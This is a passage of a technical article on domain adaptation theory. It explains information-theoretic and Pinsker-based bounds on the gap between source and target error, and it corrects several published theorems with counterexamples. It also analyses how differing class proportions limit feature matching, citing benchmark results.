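The meaning of the second column depends on which labels were used to compute it, and Cao and colleagues don't specify this. With the sliding map in the interval example, I(D;Z) is 0, and I(Z;Y) computed from source labels alone is 1 bit, the highest possible value. The features look ideal, yet a predictor fitted to the source is always wrong in the target. Averaging separate estimates of I(Z;Y) from each domain also gives 1 bit, because the value is the same in the target. Only an estimate from the pooled domains reveals the conflict, because there I(Z;Y) falls to 0.

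A high pooled estimate of I(Z;Y) would be informative, since I(D;Y|Z) cannot exceed H(Y) − I(Z;Y). For a label with two equally common classes, a pooled value of 0.66 bits would limit I(D;Y|Z) to 0.34 bits. But that limit does not apply to operating conditions missing from the pool.

Cao and colleagues' training penalty leaves a similar gap. It pushes the average loss to be equal across training environments, but they acknowledge that equal average losses don't make the full label distributions equal.

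The results on held-out data are better evidence of transfer, and they are mixed. On the jet engines, prediction error (root mean squared error) fell only from 45.49 to 45.22, less than the variation between random seeds, although estimated label information had tripled. The comparison is indirect, because the final predictor learns from real and generated data rather than from Z. On a gas-sensor dataset, where the test batches come later than the training batches, accuracy rose from 64.8% to 69.1%, well beyond the variation between seeds.

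## How do the two terms limit the gap in prediction error?

If the pair (Y, Z) has the same distribution in both domains, every predictor has the same risk in both. With real features, the two distributions are only approximately equal, and I(D;Y,Z), the sum of I(D;Z) and I(D;Y|Z), measures how much they differ. Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound on the difference between source and target risk in terms of this sum.

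### From bits to error rates

Let P_S and P_T be the joint distributions of labels and features in the source and the target. The total variation between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any single event:

TV = max |P_S(A) − P_T(A)|, over all events A

In the fur colour example, where the meaning of each colour flips between grass and snow, the event "colour agrees with the label" has probability 0.9 on grass and 0.1 on snow. No other event defined by the label and the features has a larger difference in probability, so TV is 0.8. A mistake by a given predictor is also such an event, so the predictor's error rates in the two domains differ by at most TV. The same limit holds for any loss between 0 and 1, because its expected value is the average, over t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the loss exceeds t.

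The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average, under P, of the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's. Pinsker's inequality states that KL(P‖Q) ≥ 2·TV² when the logarithm is natural, so that the unit is the nat. If π is the target's share of the pool and M = (1−π)P_S + πP_T is the pooled distribution, mutual information is an average of two such divergences:

I(D;Y,Z) = (1−π)·KL(P_S‖M) + π·KL(P_T‖M)

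Because M is a mixture, its total variation from P_S is π·TV and its total variation from P_T is (1−π)·TV. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each divergence gives

I(D;Y,Z) ≥ 2(1−π)π²·TV² + 2π(1−π)²·TV² = 2π(1−π)·TV²

and therefore

|target risk − source risk| ≤ TV ≤ √( I(D;Y,Z) / (2π(1−π)) )

With equal shares, the right-hand side is √(2I). In the fur colour example, I is 0.531 bits, or 0.368 nats, so the limit is 0.86. The grass rule is wrong on 10% of grass pictures and 90% of snow pictures, so the actual gap is 0.80.

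Because the bound takes a square root, the total must be very small to guarantee a small gap. With equal shares, guaranteeing a gap of at most five percentage points requires a total of no more than 0.0018 bits. Above 0.72 bits, the limit exceeds 1 and is useless. With equal shares, the best possible domain classifier has an error rate of (1 − TV)/2, where TV now compares the features alone. If it errs 40% of the time, the feature distributions differ by 0.2, which is enough for a gap of 20 percentage points, even though 40% might look close to chance.

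Dong and colleagues prove a version for many domains, which limits how much the risk in a randomly drawn target domain differs from the average over all domains. For losses between 0 and 1, the probability of a difference of at least ε is at most √(I/2)/ε. For example, if I is 0.005 nats, the probability of a difference of 0.2 or more is at most 25%.

### Why the target share matters

The risks and the total variation depend only on the two domains. The mutual information also depends on how many examples of each are in the pool, and the factor π(1−π) corrects for this. In the fur colour example the true gap is 0.80 throughout:

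| Target share π | I(D;Y\|Z) in bits | Limit with the factor | √(2I), factor ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.531 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.211 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 1% | 0.025 | 0.93 | 0.19 |

Anyone who applied √(2I) to the pool with 1% target data would conclude that the grass rule loses at most 19 points on snow, when it loses 80. The simplest remedy is to give the domains equal weight when estimating the information, whatever the sample sizes. (This doesn't make a handful of target labels any less noisy.)

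As π approaches zero, I(D;Y,Z)/π approaches KL(P_T‖P_S), and the limit on the gap becomes √(KL(P_T‖P_S)/2). Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *KL Guided Domain Adaptation*, prove this form directly:

target loss ≤ source loss + (M/√2)·√( KL between the features + average KL between the labels given the features )

Here M is the largest possible loss, and the two divergences under the root are the counterparts of I(D;Z) and I(D;Y|Z). For the fur colour example with a 0–1 loss, the bound limits the gap to 0.94. Log loss has no maximum, so Nguyen and colleagues impose one by giving every class a probability of at least e^(−M). They suggest M = 3, which sets the minimum probability at about 5%. This works for at most 20 classes, because the probabilities must sum to 1. With 1,000 classes, M has to be at least 6.9, and the bound grows in proportion to M.

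Nguyen and colleagues' training method penalises only the divergence between features, because it has no target labels. They justify leaving out the other term by arguing that it can't exceed the corresponding divergence for the raw inputs, provided that the features keep all of the source's label information and that the same inputs can occur in both domains. These conditions exclude the failures described earlier, because fur colour lacks label information that the whole picture contains, and the two intervals have no inputs in common.

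When the two domains have equal shares, the mutual information between the domain and a variable is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between that variable's two distributions. *Beyond H-Divergence* (Shui, Chen and colleagues, 2020) bases a theory of adaptation on this divergence and splits it into the same two parts. For a loss between 0 and 1, however, the preprint multiplies the square root of the divergence by 1/√2, which is too small; the derivation above gives √2. With the preprint's constant, the limit on the gap in the fur colour example would be 0.52 with the divergence in bits and 0.43 in nats, but the actual gap is larger than both.

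### Three older bounds

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, wanted a distance that researchers could estimate from unlabelled samples. No method can estimate total variation reliably from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. They therefore fixed a class H of available classifiers and counted only the differences that matter to that class. Their distance d is the largest change between domains in how often two classifiers from H disagree. Leaving out the terms for finite samples, their bound is

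target error ≤ source error + d + λ*

where λ* is the lowest combined error, source plus target, of any single classifier in H.

The proof compares any classifier h with h*, the classifier that achieves λ*. On the target, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate differs between the source and the target by at most d. On the source, they disagree at a rate no greater than the sum of their error rates. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

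If I(D;Z) = 0, then d vanishes for every class H, but a d near zero for one class does not imply that I(D;Z) is near zero. In Shui and colleagues' example of alternating source and target points, described earlier, classifiers that only compare a point with a threshold barely distinguish the two domains, although the point's exact position identifies its domain and so carries one bit of information about it.

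λ* can be positive even when both information terms are zero. If the two domains have equal shares and every classifier is allowed, λ* is twice the lowest error rate on the pooled features. That error rate is zero only if H(Y|Z) is zero. H(Y|Z) is the sum of I(D;Y|Z) and H(Y|D,Z), the uncertainty about Y that remains when both the domain and the features are known. λ* also changes with the features, as the interval example showed.

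Zhao and colleagues replaced λ* with a direct comparison of the domains. Let f_S(z) and f_T(z) be the probabilities of label 1 given the features in the source and in the target. Their Theorem 4.1 is

target error ≤ source error + d + min{ E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T| }

where E_S and E_T are averages over source and target examples. The last part is the average difference between the two labelling functions, taken in whichever domain makes it smaller. If I(D;Y|Z) = 0, the functions agree wherever both domains have features, and this part vanishes there.

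The Theorem 4.1 of Li and colleagues brings in labelled target data. With n labelled source examples and m labelled target examples, let w = m/(n+m). Apart from a term for finite samples, their bound is

target error ≤ w·(error on labelled target data) + (1−w)·( source error + d + difference between labelling functions + noise )

The noise is the average distance between the label (0 or 1) and the probability that it is 1 given the features, summed over the two domains. If labelled target examples make up 1% of the labelled data, the bound still includes 99% of both the domain differences and the noise. Ben-David and colleagues had already analysed such mixtures of source and target error, with a weight the researcher can choose. They found that the best weight depends on the sample sizes and the distance between the domains. On a sentiment-classification task, intermediate weights performed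 better than using only source data, using only target data, or weighting every example equally, as Li and colleagues' theorem does.

| Bound | I(D;Z) = 0 removes | I(D;Y\|Z) = 0 removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-David and colleagues | Distance d | Nothing by itself | Source error, λ* |
| Zhao and colleagues | Distance d | Difference between labelling functions | Source error |
| Li and colleagues | Distance d | Difference between labelling functions | Source and target errors, noise |
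| Pinsker bound | First term under the root | Second term under the root | Source risk |

The entries for labelling functions assume that the two domains share their feature values.

### Do the theorems hold as stated?

Zhao and colleagues state their theorem for any class of functions H, but it does not hold for every class. Suppose every animal in the source is a bear with round ears and every animal in the target is a dog with pointed ears. One labelling function, "pointed ears mean dog", is correct in both domains, so the last part of the bound is zero. Now let H contain only two classifiers, one that always answers "bear" and one that always answers "dog". They disagree on every picture in both domains, so d is zero too. The classifier that always answers "bear" has a source error of 0 and a target error of 1, so the theorem would require 1 ≤ 0.

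The fault is in one step of the proof. Zhao and colleagues treat the target error of h as the disagreement between h and f_T on the target, then bound it by their disagreement on the source plus d. The lemma they use for this step applies only when both functions belong to H, and f_T may not. Their second version of the argument has the same problem with f_S. The printed theorem uses the smaller of the two averages, so it requires both labelling functions to belong to H. If only one does, the bound is valid with only one of the averages.

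This condition matters in practice because the final predictor in a neural network is often linear in the features, while the true label probabilities can have any shape. One solution is to replace d with the full total variation. Ben-David and colleagues' first theorem does this and holds for any classifier, but researchers can't estimate that distance. The alternative is to keep d and add the errors, in both domains, of the closest approximation to f_T in H. When f_S and f_T are the same function, the sum of these errors is again λ*.

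Even where the condition holds, the replacement for λ* is never smaller than λ*. If f_S belongs to H, it has no source error and a target error of E_T|f_S − f_T|, so λ* can't exceed that average. If f_T belongs to H, the same argument shows that λ* can't exceed E_S|f_S − f_T|. In the interval example, before any mapping, the classifiers output 0 on one interval and 1 elsewhere. The one that outputs 0 from −1 to −1/2 makes no source errors and is wrong on half of the target, so λ* is 1/2, the same as the last part of Zhao and colleagues' bound. They put λ* at 1 and therefore present the example as a case in which their bound is tighter. Their theorem's contribution is a clearer account of why transfer fails, since it separates a change in labelling from a change in features.

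The example of the bears and dogs is also a counterexample to the theorem of Li and colleagues as stated. With large samples, the theorem's right-hand side comes to w, while the target error is 1.

Li and colleagues also describe the noise as a constant that depends only on the domains, so their training objective leaves it out. But they define it using the probability of the label given Z, so it also depends on g. If the features determine the species, the noise in each domain is 0. If the only feature is ear shape, and it indicates the right species 80% of the time, the noise is 0.32. For a constant feature with balanced classes, it is 0.5. They criticise λ* for this same weakness, that it can change as the features change.

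The noise in a domain is at most twice the error rate of any classifier that uses the features there, so training for low error on labelled data also limits the noise. For yes-or-no classification, the noise terms are unnecessary because the probability of error already equals the distance between the classifier's answer and the labelling function f. Given the features, a classifier that answers 1 errs with probability 1 − f, and one that answers 0 errs with probability f. Regression is different because predictions can fall between the possible labels.

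A similar problem affects a theorem by Dong and colleagues, which replaces I(D;Y|Z) with L*, the lowest pooled error that any predictor can reach from the features. They interpret L* as the level of label noise in the data and conclude that matching helps when it is low. In the interval example, each raw input determines its label, so there is no label noise, yet L* is 1/2 after the sliding map. The theorem still holds, but L* also includes error caused by the features.

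### A small gap is not a small error

All of these results compare one domain with another. With the constant map and balanced classes, both information terms are zero and the Pinsker bound correctly gives a gap of zero, although every predictor errs half the time. Guaranteeing accuracy therefore also requires a small source risk.

Federici and colleagues make the missing part explicit in their Proposition 2. Write q(y|z) for the probability that the predictor gives to label y, and p_T(y|z) for the true probability in the target. For features that are a fixed function of the input, the predictor's excess log loss in the target has the two parts mentioned earlier:

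excess target loss = I_T(X;Y|Z) + KL( p_T(y|z) ‖ q(y|z) )

The first part, the information loss, is the label information that the features discard. The second, the latent test error, is the mismatch between the predictor and the target. With stochastic features, the sum of the two is only an upper limit.

Suppose that the whole picture always reveals the species, that classes are balanced, and that the domains have equal weight. A predictor fitted perfectly to the source then has these values in bits:

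| Feature | I(D;Z) | I(D;Y\|Z) | Information loss in target | Latent test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fur colour that flips | 0 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 2.54 |
| Species | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The constant has the same information term as the species, although the constant is useless for prediction and the species predicts perfectly. Fur colour loses less information than the constant, but its total excess is 3.01 bits, compared with 1 bit for the constant, because the predictor assigns high probability to wrong answers.

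Proposition 3 of Federici and colleagues links the latent test error to the invariant-risk condition. For a feature value z that occurs in both domains, it states that

√JS( p_T(y|z), q(y|z) ) ≤ √( I(D;Y|Z=z) / (2α) ) + √( ½·KL( p_S(y|z) ‖ q(y|z) ) )

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence and α is the share of the rarer domain. The last term measures how well the predictor fits the source. If the fit is perfect and the domain adds nothing about the label at z, the predictor is also correct for the target at z. With equal shares, the fur colour example meets the limit exactly, since both sides squared are 0.531 bits.

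This inequality also needs a correction, because Federici and colleagues define α from the overall shares of the domains, but the argument requires the shares among examples with that particular feature value. Suppose the domains are equally common overall, but 99% of the animals with pointed ears are on grass. If 90% of those on grass and 10% of those on snow are dogs, then I(D;Y|Z=z) for pointed ears is only 0.025 bits. With α = 1/2 and a perfect source fit, the proposition would limit the divergence to 0.025 bits, when it is actually 0.531. With the 1% share among animals with pointed ears, the limit is 1.24 bits, which is correct but useless, because the divergence never exceeds 1 bit.

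If I(D;Z) = 0, the local and overall shares are the same at every feature value, and the original statement holds. Feature matching therefore helps here even though it does nothing by itself to align the labels. It ensures that a small average value of I(D;Y|Z) can't hide a large disagreement at feature values where one domain is rare. (If I(D;Y|Z=z) is exactly zero, the shares don't matter.)

A small Jensen–Shannon divergence also doesn't always mean a small log loss. If one of two labels occurs 1% of the time and a predictor gives it zero probability, the divergence is only 0.005 bits but the log loss is infinite. A minimum probability for each class, like the one Nguyen and colleagues impose, prevents this.

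Proposition 3 does not limit the information loss. Federici and colleagues therefore also aim to keep as much label information as possible while reducing I(D;Y|Z). They do this by minimising the prediction loss on the training data, reasoning that the same features are usually informative in both domains. But if ear shape identified the species perfectly on grass and was unrelated to it on snow, the information loss from using ear shape alone would be zero in the source and one bit in the target.

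## What happens when class proportions differ between domains?

As shown earlier using the chain rule, no features can satisfy both feature matching and the invariant-risk condition when class proportions differ between domains. Training therefore cannot achieve what Li and colleagues call the intrinsic objective, independence of the pair (Y, Z) from D. This is the case in the earlier example, where dogs make up half the animals on grass and 90% of those on snow.

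### How large the conflict is

Perfectly matched features violate the invariant-risk condition by I(D;Y) + I(D;Z|Y), which is at least I(D;Y), or 0.147 bits for the dogs and bears when both domains have equal weight. With two classes, matched features can reach this minimum only by being useless. Reaching it requires I(D;Z|Y) = 0, so that each species has the same feature distribution on grass as on snow. Call these distributions p_dog and p_bear. Feature matching then requires

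0.5·p_dog + 0.5·p_bear = 0.9·p_dog + 0.1·p_bear

which simplifies to p_dog = p_bear, so the feature contains no information about the species. Any matched feature that helps to tell dogs from bears has an I(D;Y|Z) above 0.147 bits. (Three or more classes leave some room. If wolves replace some of the bears on snow while the share of dogs stays the same, a feature that only separates dogs from everything else can match and still be informative.)

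### A lower bound on the errors

The loss in accuracy follows from counting. Let a be the share of dogs in the grass domain and b their share in the snow domain. A predictor that uses matched features receives the same distribution of inputs in both domains, so it predicts "dog" at the same rate p in both.

In either domain, the rate of "dog" answers minus the true share of dogs equals the share of bears called dogs minus the share of dogs called bears. The error rate is the sum of those two shares, so it is at least |p − a| on grass and at least |p − b| on snow. Therefore

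source error + target error ≥ |p − a| + |p − b| ≥ |a − b| = Δ

In the example, Δ is 0.4. A predictor that makes no mistakes on grass answers "dog" half the time there, so it also answers "dog" half the time on snow. Since 90% of the animals on snow are dogs, at least 40% of its answers there are wrong. A predictor that answers "dog" 70% of the time could have an error rate of 20% in each domain, but the two error rates would still add up to at least 40%.

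If the features match only approximately, the rates of "dog" answers can differ by at most the total variation between the two feature distributions, so the two errors must sum to at least Δ minus that total variation. If a predictor errs 5% of the time in each domain, the total variation between its features on grass and on snow must be at least Δ − 0.1 = 0.3, and the best domain classifier errs at most 35% of the time. That classifier's success doesn't show that the features need more matching, because a predictor this accurate requires the difference.

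For more than two classes, the same argument works with Δ as the total variation between the two sets of class proportions.

### The Jensen–Shannon version

The better-known result is Theorem 4.3 in the 2019 paper by Zhao and colleagues. Write JS(Y) for the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the class proportions of the two domains, and JS(Z) for the divergence between their feature distributions. If JS(Y) is at least as large as JS(Z), then

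source error + target error ≥ ½·( √JS(Y) − √JS(Z) )²

The proof has four steps:

1. The predictions are a function of the features, so the divergence between the predictions in the two domains is at most JS(Z).
2. The square root of the divergence obeys the triangle inequality. The path from the true labels on grass to those on snow can go through the predictions on grass and the predictions on snow, so √JS(Y) is at most the sum of three distances, the middle one being at most √JS(Z).
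3. The other two distances compare labels with predictions inside one domain. In bits, the divergence is at most the total variation, which is at most the error rate. Each of these distances is therefore at most the square root of an error rate.
4. The sum √s + √t is at most √(2(s + t)). Applying this to the two error rates, rearranging and squaring gives the theorem.

With equal domain weights and perfect matching, the right-hand side is half of I(D;Y), or 0.073 in the example, less than a fifth of the 0.4 found by counting. The gap comes from the last two steps. For the predictor that is perfect on grass and wrong on 40% of snow pictures, the triangle inequality is exact, with 0.383 on both sides. Step 3 then replaces 0.383 with √0.4 = 0.632, and step 4 replaces that with √0.8 = 0.894.

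When the features match perfectly across domains, the Jensen–Shannon bound is at most half the elementary bound, because JS(Y) is at most Δ. When they match imperfectly, the Jensen–Shannon bound can be larger. For example, if the features differ by a total variation of 0.4 but JS(Z) is only 0.119 bits, the elementary minimum is 0 and the Jensen–Shannon minimum is 0.0007.

Zhao and colleagues also show that using a separate feature map for each domain doesn't help, since the proof depends only on the distributions of the features and a shared predictor. They acknowledge that their bound isn't always tight. In the interval example, the class proportions are equal, so both bounds are zero, yet the errors sum to 1.

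However, they claim more than the theorem proves when they write that if class proportions differ significantly, reducing the feature distance and the source error "will only increase the target error". The theorem shows only that the lower bound on the sum of the source and target errors rises. A model whose errors are far above that bound can match its features more closely and still improve in the target domain, as happened early in training in their experiments.

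### The lowest log loss with matched features

Log loss has an exact answer. In *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, Zhao and colleagues prove that if the input X determines both the label and the domain, the lowest log loss under perfect matching is

minimum of H(Y|Z) = Δ·H(D)

Their proof compares sets of feature values. A shorter one minimises a concave function over a square.

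For a feature value z, let u be the probability of "dog" on grass and v the probability of "dog" on snow. Let π be the target's share of the pool. Because the features match, the target's share among examples with the value z is also π. The pooled probability of "dog" at z is then (1−π)u + πv, and the uncertainty about the species there is

φ(u, v) = h( (1−π)u + πv )

where h is the entropy of a coin with that probability of heads. Each feature value is a point (u, v) in the unit square. The average position of these points is (a, b), because both domains have the same distribution of z. The problem is to place the points so that they average to (a, b) and the mean of φ is as small as possible.

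Since φ is concave, replacing any point by a mixture of the four corners with the same average position never increases the mean of φ. So it is enough to consider the corners:

| Corner (u, v) | Animals on grass | Animals on snow | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Dogs | Dogs | 0 |
| (0, 0) | Bears | Bears | 0 |
| (0, 1) | Bears | Dogs | H(D) |
| (1, 0) | Dogs | Bears | H(D) |

The share of examples at (0, 1) minus the share at (1, 0) must equal b − a, so the two shares add up to at least Δ. The mean of φ is therefore at least Δ·H(D), and it equals this bound when one of the two corners is empty.

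For the dogs and bears, this gives a feature with three values. With 100 photographs in each domain, the best matched feature sorts them like this:

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass (source) | 50 dogs | 10 bears | 40 bears |
| Snow (target) | 50 dogs | 10 bears | 40 dogs |

The feature has the same distribution in both domains, but value 3 means "bear" on grass and "dog" on snow. To compute it, g has to determine both the species and the background from X. It then sends 40 of the 50 grass bears and 40 of the 90 snow dogs to value 3, chosen at random if necessary. The theorem therefore assumes that X determines both species and background, although the lower bound doesn't need this assumption.

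### The 50% and 90% example

With equal domain weights, three representations compare as follows, with information and entropy in bits:

| Representation | I(D;Z) | I(D;Y\|Z) | H(Y\|Z) | Lowest sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species, Z = Y | 0.147 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | 0 | 0.147 | 0.881 | 0.6 |
| Best matched feature | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The perfect representation violates feature matching. A domain classifier that sees only the species can guess "snow" for dogs and "grass" for bears, and it is wrong 30% of the time instead of 50%, so domain-adversarial training would penalise the model. Any representation that determines the label incurs a penalty, because it contains at least as much information about the domain as the label does. The minimum amount of domain information is exactly I(D;Y) (Theorem 4.2 of the 2022 paper).

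Matching the features further can only lose label information. The best matched feature is much more useful than the constant feature, but it violates the invariant-risk condition by nearly three times as much. If the predictor also knew the domain, it would have no remaining uncertainty about the label.

The Pinsker bound is loose here. For the perfect representation, the total I(D;Y,Z) is 0.147 bits, so the bound allows a gap of up to 45 percentage points between the domains, while the actual gap is zero.

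The log-loss minimum also depends on how much of the pool comes from each domain. If snow pictures make up 1% of the pool, H(D) falls to 0.081 bits and the minimum to 0.032 bits, but the two error rates must still sum to at least 0.4. Zhao and colleagues explain that a classifier can achieve invariance by making its mistakes in the smaller group. In the example, the best predictor would be almost certain that value 3 is a bear, so it would misclassify 40% of the animals on snow.

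### When the input leaves some doubt

Real photographs don't always determine the label. Zhao and colleagues say in a footnote that Δ·H(D) is then an additional cost, on top of the uncertainty that the input itself leaves. This isn't true in general. Suppose the animal is hidden and only the background is visible. The best predictor from the picture uses the base rate for that background and has a log loss of 0.734 bits. Matched features can't contain any information about the background, so the best predictor from them uses the pooled base rate and has a log loss of 0.881 bits. Matching costs 0.147 bits, not 0.4. (Adding 0.4 to 0.734 would give 1.13 bits, which is more than the log loss of a coin toss.)

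When the input determines the domain, matching features across domains adds at least I(D;Y) to the loss. The input X then determines both the domain D and the features Z, so H(Y|X) is at most H(Y|D,Z). The added loss, H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X), is therefore at least I(D;Y|Z), which is at least I(D;Y) when the features are matched. In the hidden-animals example, the added loss is exactly I(D;Y).

The error has a similar minimum when labels are numerical. Matched features give the same average prediction in both domains, so the mean squared error can't be lower than the variance of the domains' average labels. If animals average 30 kg on grass and 50 kg on snow, and the two domains count equally, any predictor that uses matched features has a root mean squared error of at least 10 kg. Zhao and colleagues write the bound as the variance of the label times the label's squared correlation with the domain.

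They also describe compromises between the extremes. A model could use the species for a random half of the photographs and the best matched feature for the other half, recording which it used. That gives an I(D;Z) of 0.073 bits and a log loss of 0.2 bits, both halfway between the extremes. A feature is suboptimal if some mixture of this kind retains more label information for the same domain information.

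Zhao and colleagues applied this test to US census data, with gender as the domain and high income as the label. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes. All four methods they tried failed. The features of an adversarially trained network contained 0.202 bits about income and 0.068 bits about gender. In theory, features could contain up to 0.628 bits about income and none about gender, but that limit assumes the census attributes determine income. An ordinary network without the adversarial penalty extracted only 0.216 of the roughly 0.80 bits of uncertainty about income, so much of the gap is probably due to variation in income that no method could predict from these attributes.

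### Digits that improve and then get worse

In a 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues tested the theory on three digit datasets with different class proportions. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, and SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs. They converted every image to 16 × 16 greyscale pixels and used the original domain-adversarial method to train the same small convolutional network on four source–target pairs.

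Target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations, then declined gradually while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. Straight lines fitted to the target curves sloped downwards.

In two further experiments, the researchers made the class proportions differ more. In one, they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and used all of USPS as the target. In the other, they kept only zeros and ones in both collections and removed 70% of the source zeros. If the digits were equally common initially, Δ is about 0.27 in both cases. The decline was larger than before and well beyond the variation between five random seeds.

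Zhao and colleagues conclude that over-training the features and the domain classifier can hurt when class proportions differ. The results are consistent with that, but they don't establish it:

- Rising source accuracy with falling target accuracy is also what ordinary overfitting to the source looks like. The plots show accuracy without adaptation as a flat line, so they don't reveal whether it would have fallen too.
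- The network may have aligned some target digits with the wrong source digits, as the sliding map does in the interval example. This can happen with equal class proportions.
- Adversarial training can be unstable for reasons unrelated to either.

Zhao and colleagues don't describe a control with equal class proportions, which would have helped to distinguish between these explanations. They also don't report how closely the features matched as training went on, and without that measurement, the theorem can't be used to predict when accuracy should fall. The unbalanced experiments come closest to a control, but removing images also shrinks the source training set. The 2019 proof covers only two classes, while most of the experiments have ten.

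### Later evidence

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extended the Jensen–Shannon bound to any number of classes and to methods whose domain classifier takes both the features and the predictions as input. Their proof contains the elementary bound as an intermediate step, since it shows that the total variation between labels and predictions is at most the error rate.

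Their experiments provide a better comparison. They trained on four benchmarks as published, where the classes are fairly balanced, and again after discarding 70% of the source images from the first half of the classes. The figures are target accuracy in percent:

| Benchmark | Original, no adaptation | Original, adversarial | Unbalanced, no adaptation | Unbalanced, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
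| Digits | 77.2 | 93.2 | 75.7 | 83.2 |
| VisDA (synthetic to real images) | 48.4 | 61.9 | 49.0 | 52.9 |
| Office-31 | 77.8 | 82.7 | 75.7 | 76.2 |
| Office-Home | 56.4 | 59.6 | 51.3 | 51.8 |

On the digits, removing the source images lowered the unadapted model's accuracy by 1.5 points and the adversarially trained model's by 9.9. On the two Office benchmarks, which contain pictures of everyday objects, nearly all the benefit of adaptation disappeared. A smaller training set therefore can't account for most of the damage. These figures use the best accuracy reached at any point in training, so they hide any later decline, and someone without target labels wouldn't know when to stop training.

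Tachet des Combes and colleagues saw the same late decline on the unbalanced digits, but not in versions of the method that reweight the source classes to resemble the target. Since those versions learned from the same images, overfitting to the source probably does not explain this decline. The researchers then reweighted one part of the training objective at a time, using the true class proportions. Reweighting only the classification loss raised accuracy on the unbalanced digits from 83.2% to 84.5%, while reweighting only the matching term raised it to 94.4%. Most of the problem therefore lies in the matching term, as the theory predicts.

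They also built 100 digit tasks from random subsets of the classes. The reweighted method beat the original on all 100, and its advantage tended to be larger when the class proportions differed more. These results make it considerably more plausible that class proportions caused the decline in the 2019 experiments, but they don't prove it, and the differences in those experiments were mostly smaller.

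The unbalanced digit results also show that training didn't match the features exactly. With Δ near 0.27, the source and target errors would sum to at least 27 percentage points if the features matched exactly. The best target errors were 21.0% from MNIST to USPS and 12.5% in the other direction. Unless the source errors were substantial, the feature distributions still differed, which allowed the total error to fall below the limit for matched features.

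Class proportions can differ much more outside benchmarks. In *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a model trained on earlier disasters to classify buildings in satellite images of a new disaster as damaged or undamaged. Both the share of damaged buildings and the appearance of the damage vary between disasters. If 10% of buildings were damaged in the source and 60% in a new disaster, matched features would force the source and target error rates to sum to at least 50 percentage points. Wang and colleagues warn that matching overall feature distributions can make the features of damaged and undamaged buildings more similar, and their method uses a few labelled damaged buildings from the new disaster.

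They support this with their own lower bound, which concerns a different quantity from I(D;Z). They pair source and target examples so that the labels agree as often as possible, and consider target features that contain nothing beyond what the paired source image explains. For class proportions of 50% and 90%, the bound implies a target error of at least about 7%. But this condition is far stricter than feature matching. Given the two labels, they draw the paired images independently, so a target feature that the source image fully determines has to be constant. A constant feature has a target error of at least 10% here, so the bound doesn't measure how much feature matching increases the error.

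## What does the argument assume about the Bayes-optimal predictor?

When class proportions differ between domains, features with the same distribution in both can't also keep the distribution of Y given Z the same. One response is to give up feature matching and keep only the invariant-risk condition. If the label depends on the features in the same way in both domains, the Bayes-optimal predictor is the same function in both, so learning it in the source is enough. This argument assumes that the learner can find that predictor and that the source contains the feature values that occur in the target. Even if both assumptions hold, the predictor's risk may differ between the domains.

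### Three meanings of "invariant risk"

In this literature, "invariant risk" can mean any of three conditions. One is that Y has the same distribution given Z in every domain, that is, I(D;Y|Z) = 0. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) calls such features "equipredictive".

Another is a shared optimal predictor, which is how Arjovsky and colleagues define invariance. Features Z = g(X) meet their definition if one predictor h is optimal in every domain e at once:

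h ∈ argmin R_e(h̄ ∘ g), over all predictors h̄, for every domain e

Here R_e is the risk in domain e. Invariant risk minimisation searches for the pair (g, h) with the lowest total training risk among those that satisfy this condition.

The last is equal risk, meaning that a given predictor has the same expected loss in every domain. Krueger and colleagues use it as a training criterion. In Coloured MNIST, for example, a predictor that relies on colour has different risks in the two training domains, so equalising the risks pushes the model to rely less on colour.

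These conditions differ if, for example, 60% of the animals with pointed ears on grass are dogs, compared with 90% on snow. For these animals, the best yes/no answer is "dog" in both domains, so one classifier is optimal in both. But the label distribution differs, and so does the error rate, which is 40% on grass and 10% on snow.

### The loss function decides what must stay the same

Under log loss, the optimal predictor based on ears is no longer the same in both environments, because the best prediction is a probability of 0.6 on grass and 0.9 on snow. A model that learned to predict 0.6 on grass has a log loss of 0.80 bits on snow, where the lowest possible loss is 0.47 bits.

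Weighting the two errors unequally can have the same effect. If calling a bear a dog is five times as bad as calling a dog a bear, the best answer is "dog" only when the probability of a dog exceeds 5/6. Under this rule, the best answer is "bear" on grass and "dog" on snow.

Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, set out what has to be invariant for three common losses:

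| Loss | What must be the same in every domain |
|---|---|
| Log loss | The whole distribution of the label |
| Squared error | The average label |
| 0–1 loss | The most likely label |

With two classes coded 0 and 1, the average label is the probability of class 1, so the first two rows are equivalent. With numerical labels they differ. Suppose animals with a certain feature weigh 29 or 31 kg in one domain and 10 or 50 kg in the other, with equal probability. The best prediction under squared error is 30 kg in both, but the average squared error is 1 in one domain and 400 in the other. Li, Shen and colleagues (2021) prove in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* that I(D;Y|Z) = 0 guarantees the same average label in every domain, but the converse is false, as this example shows.

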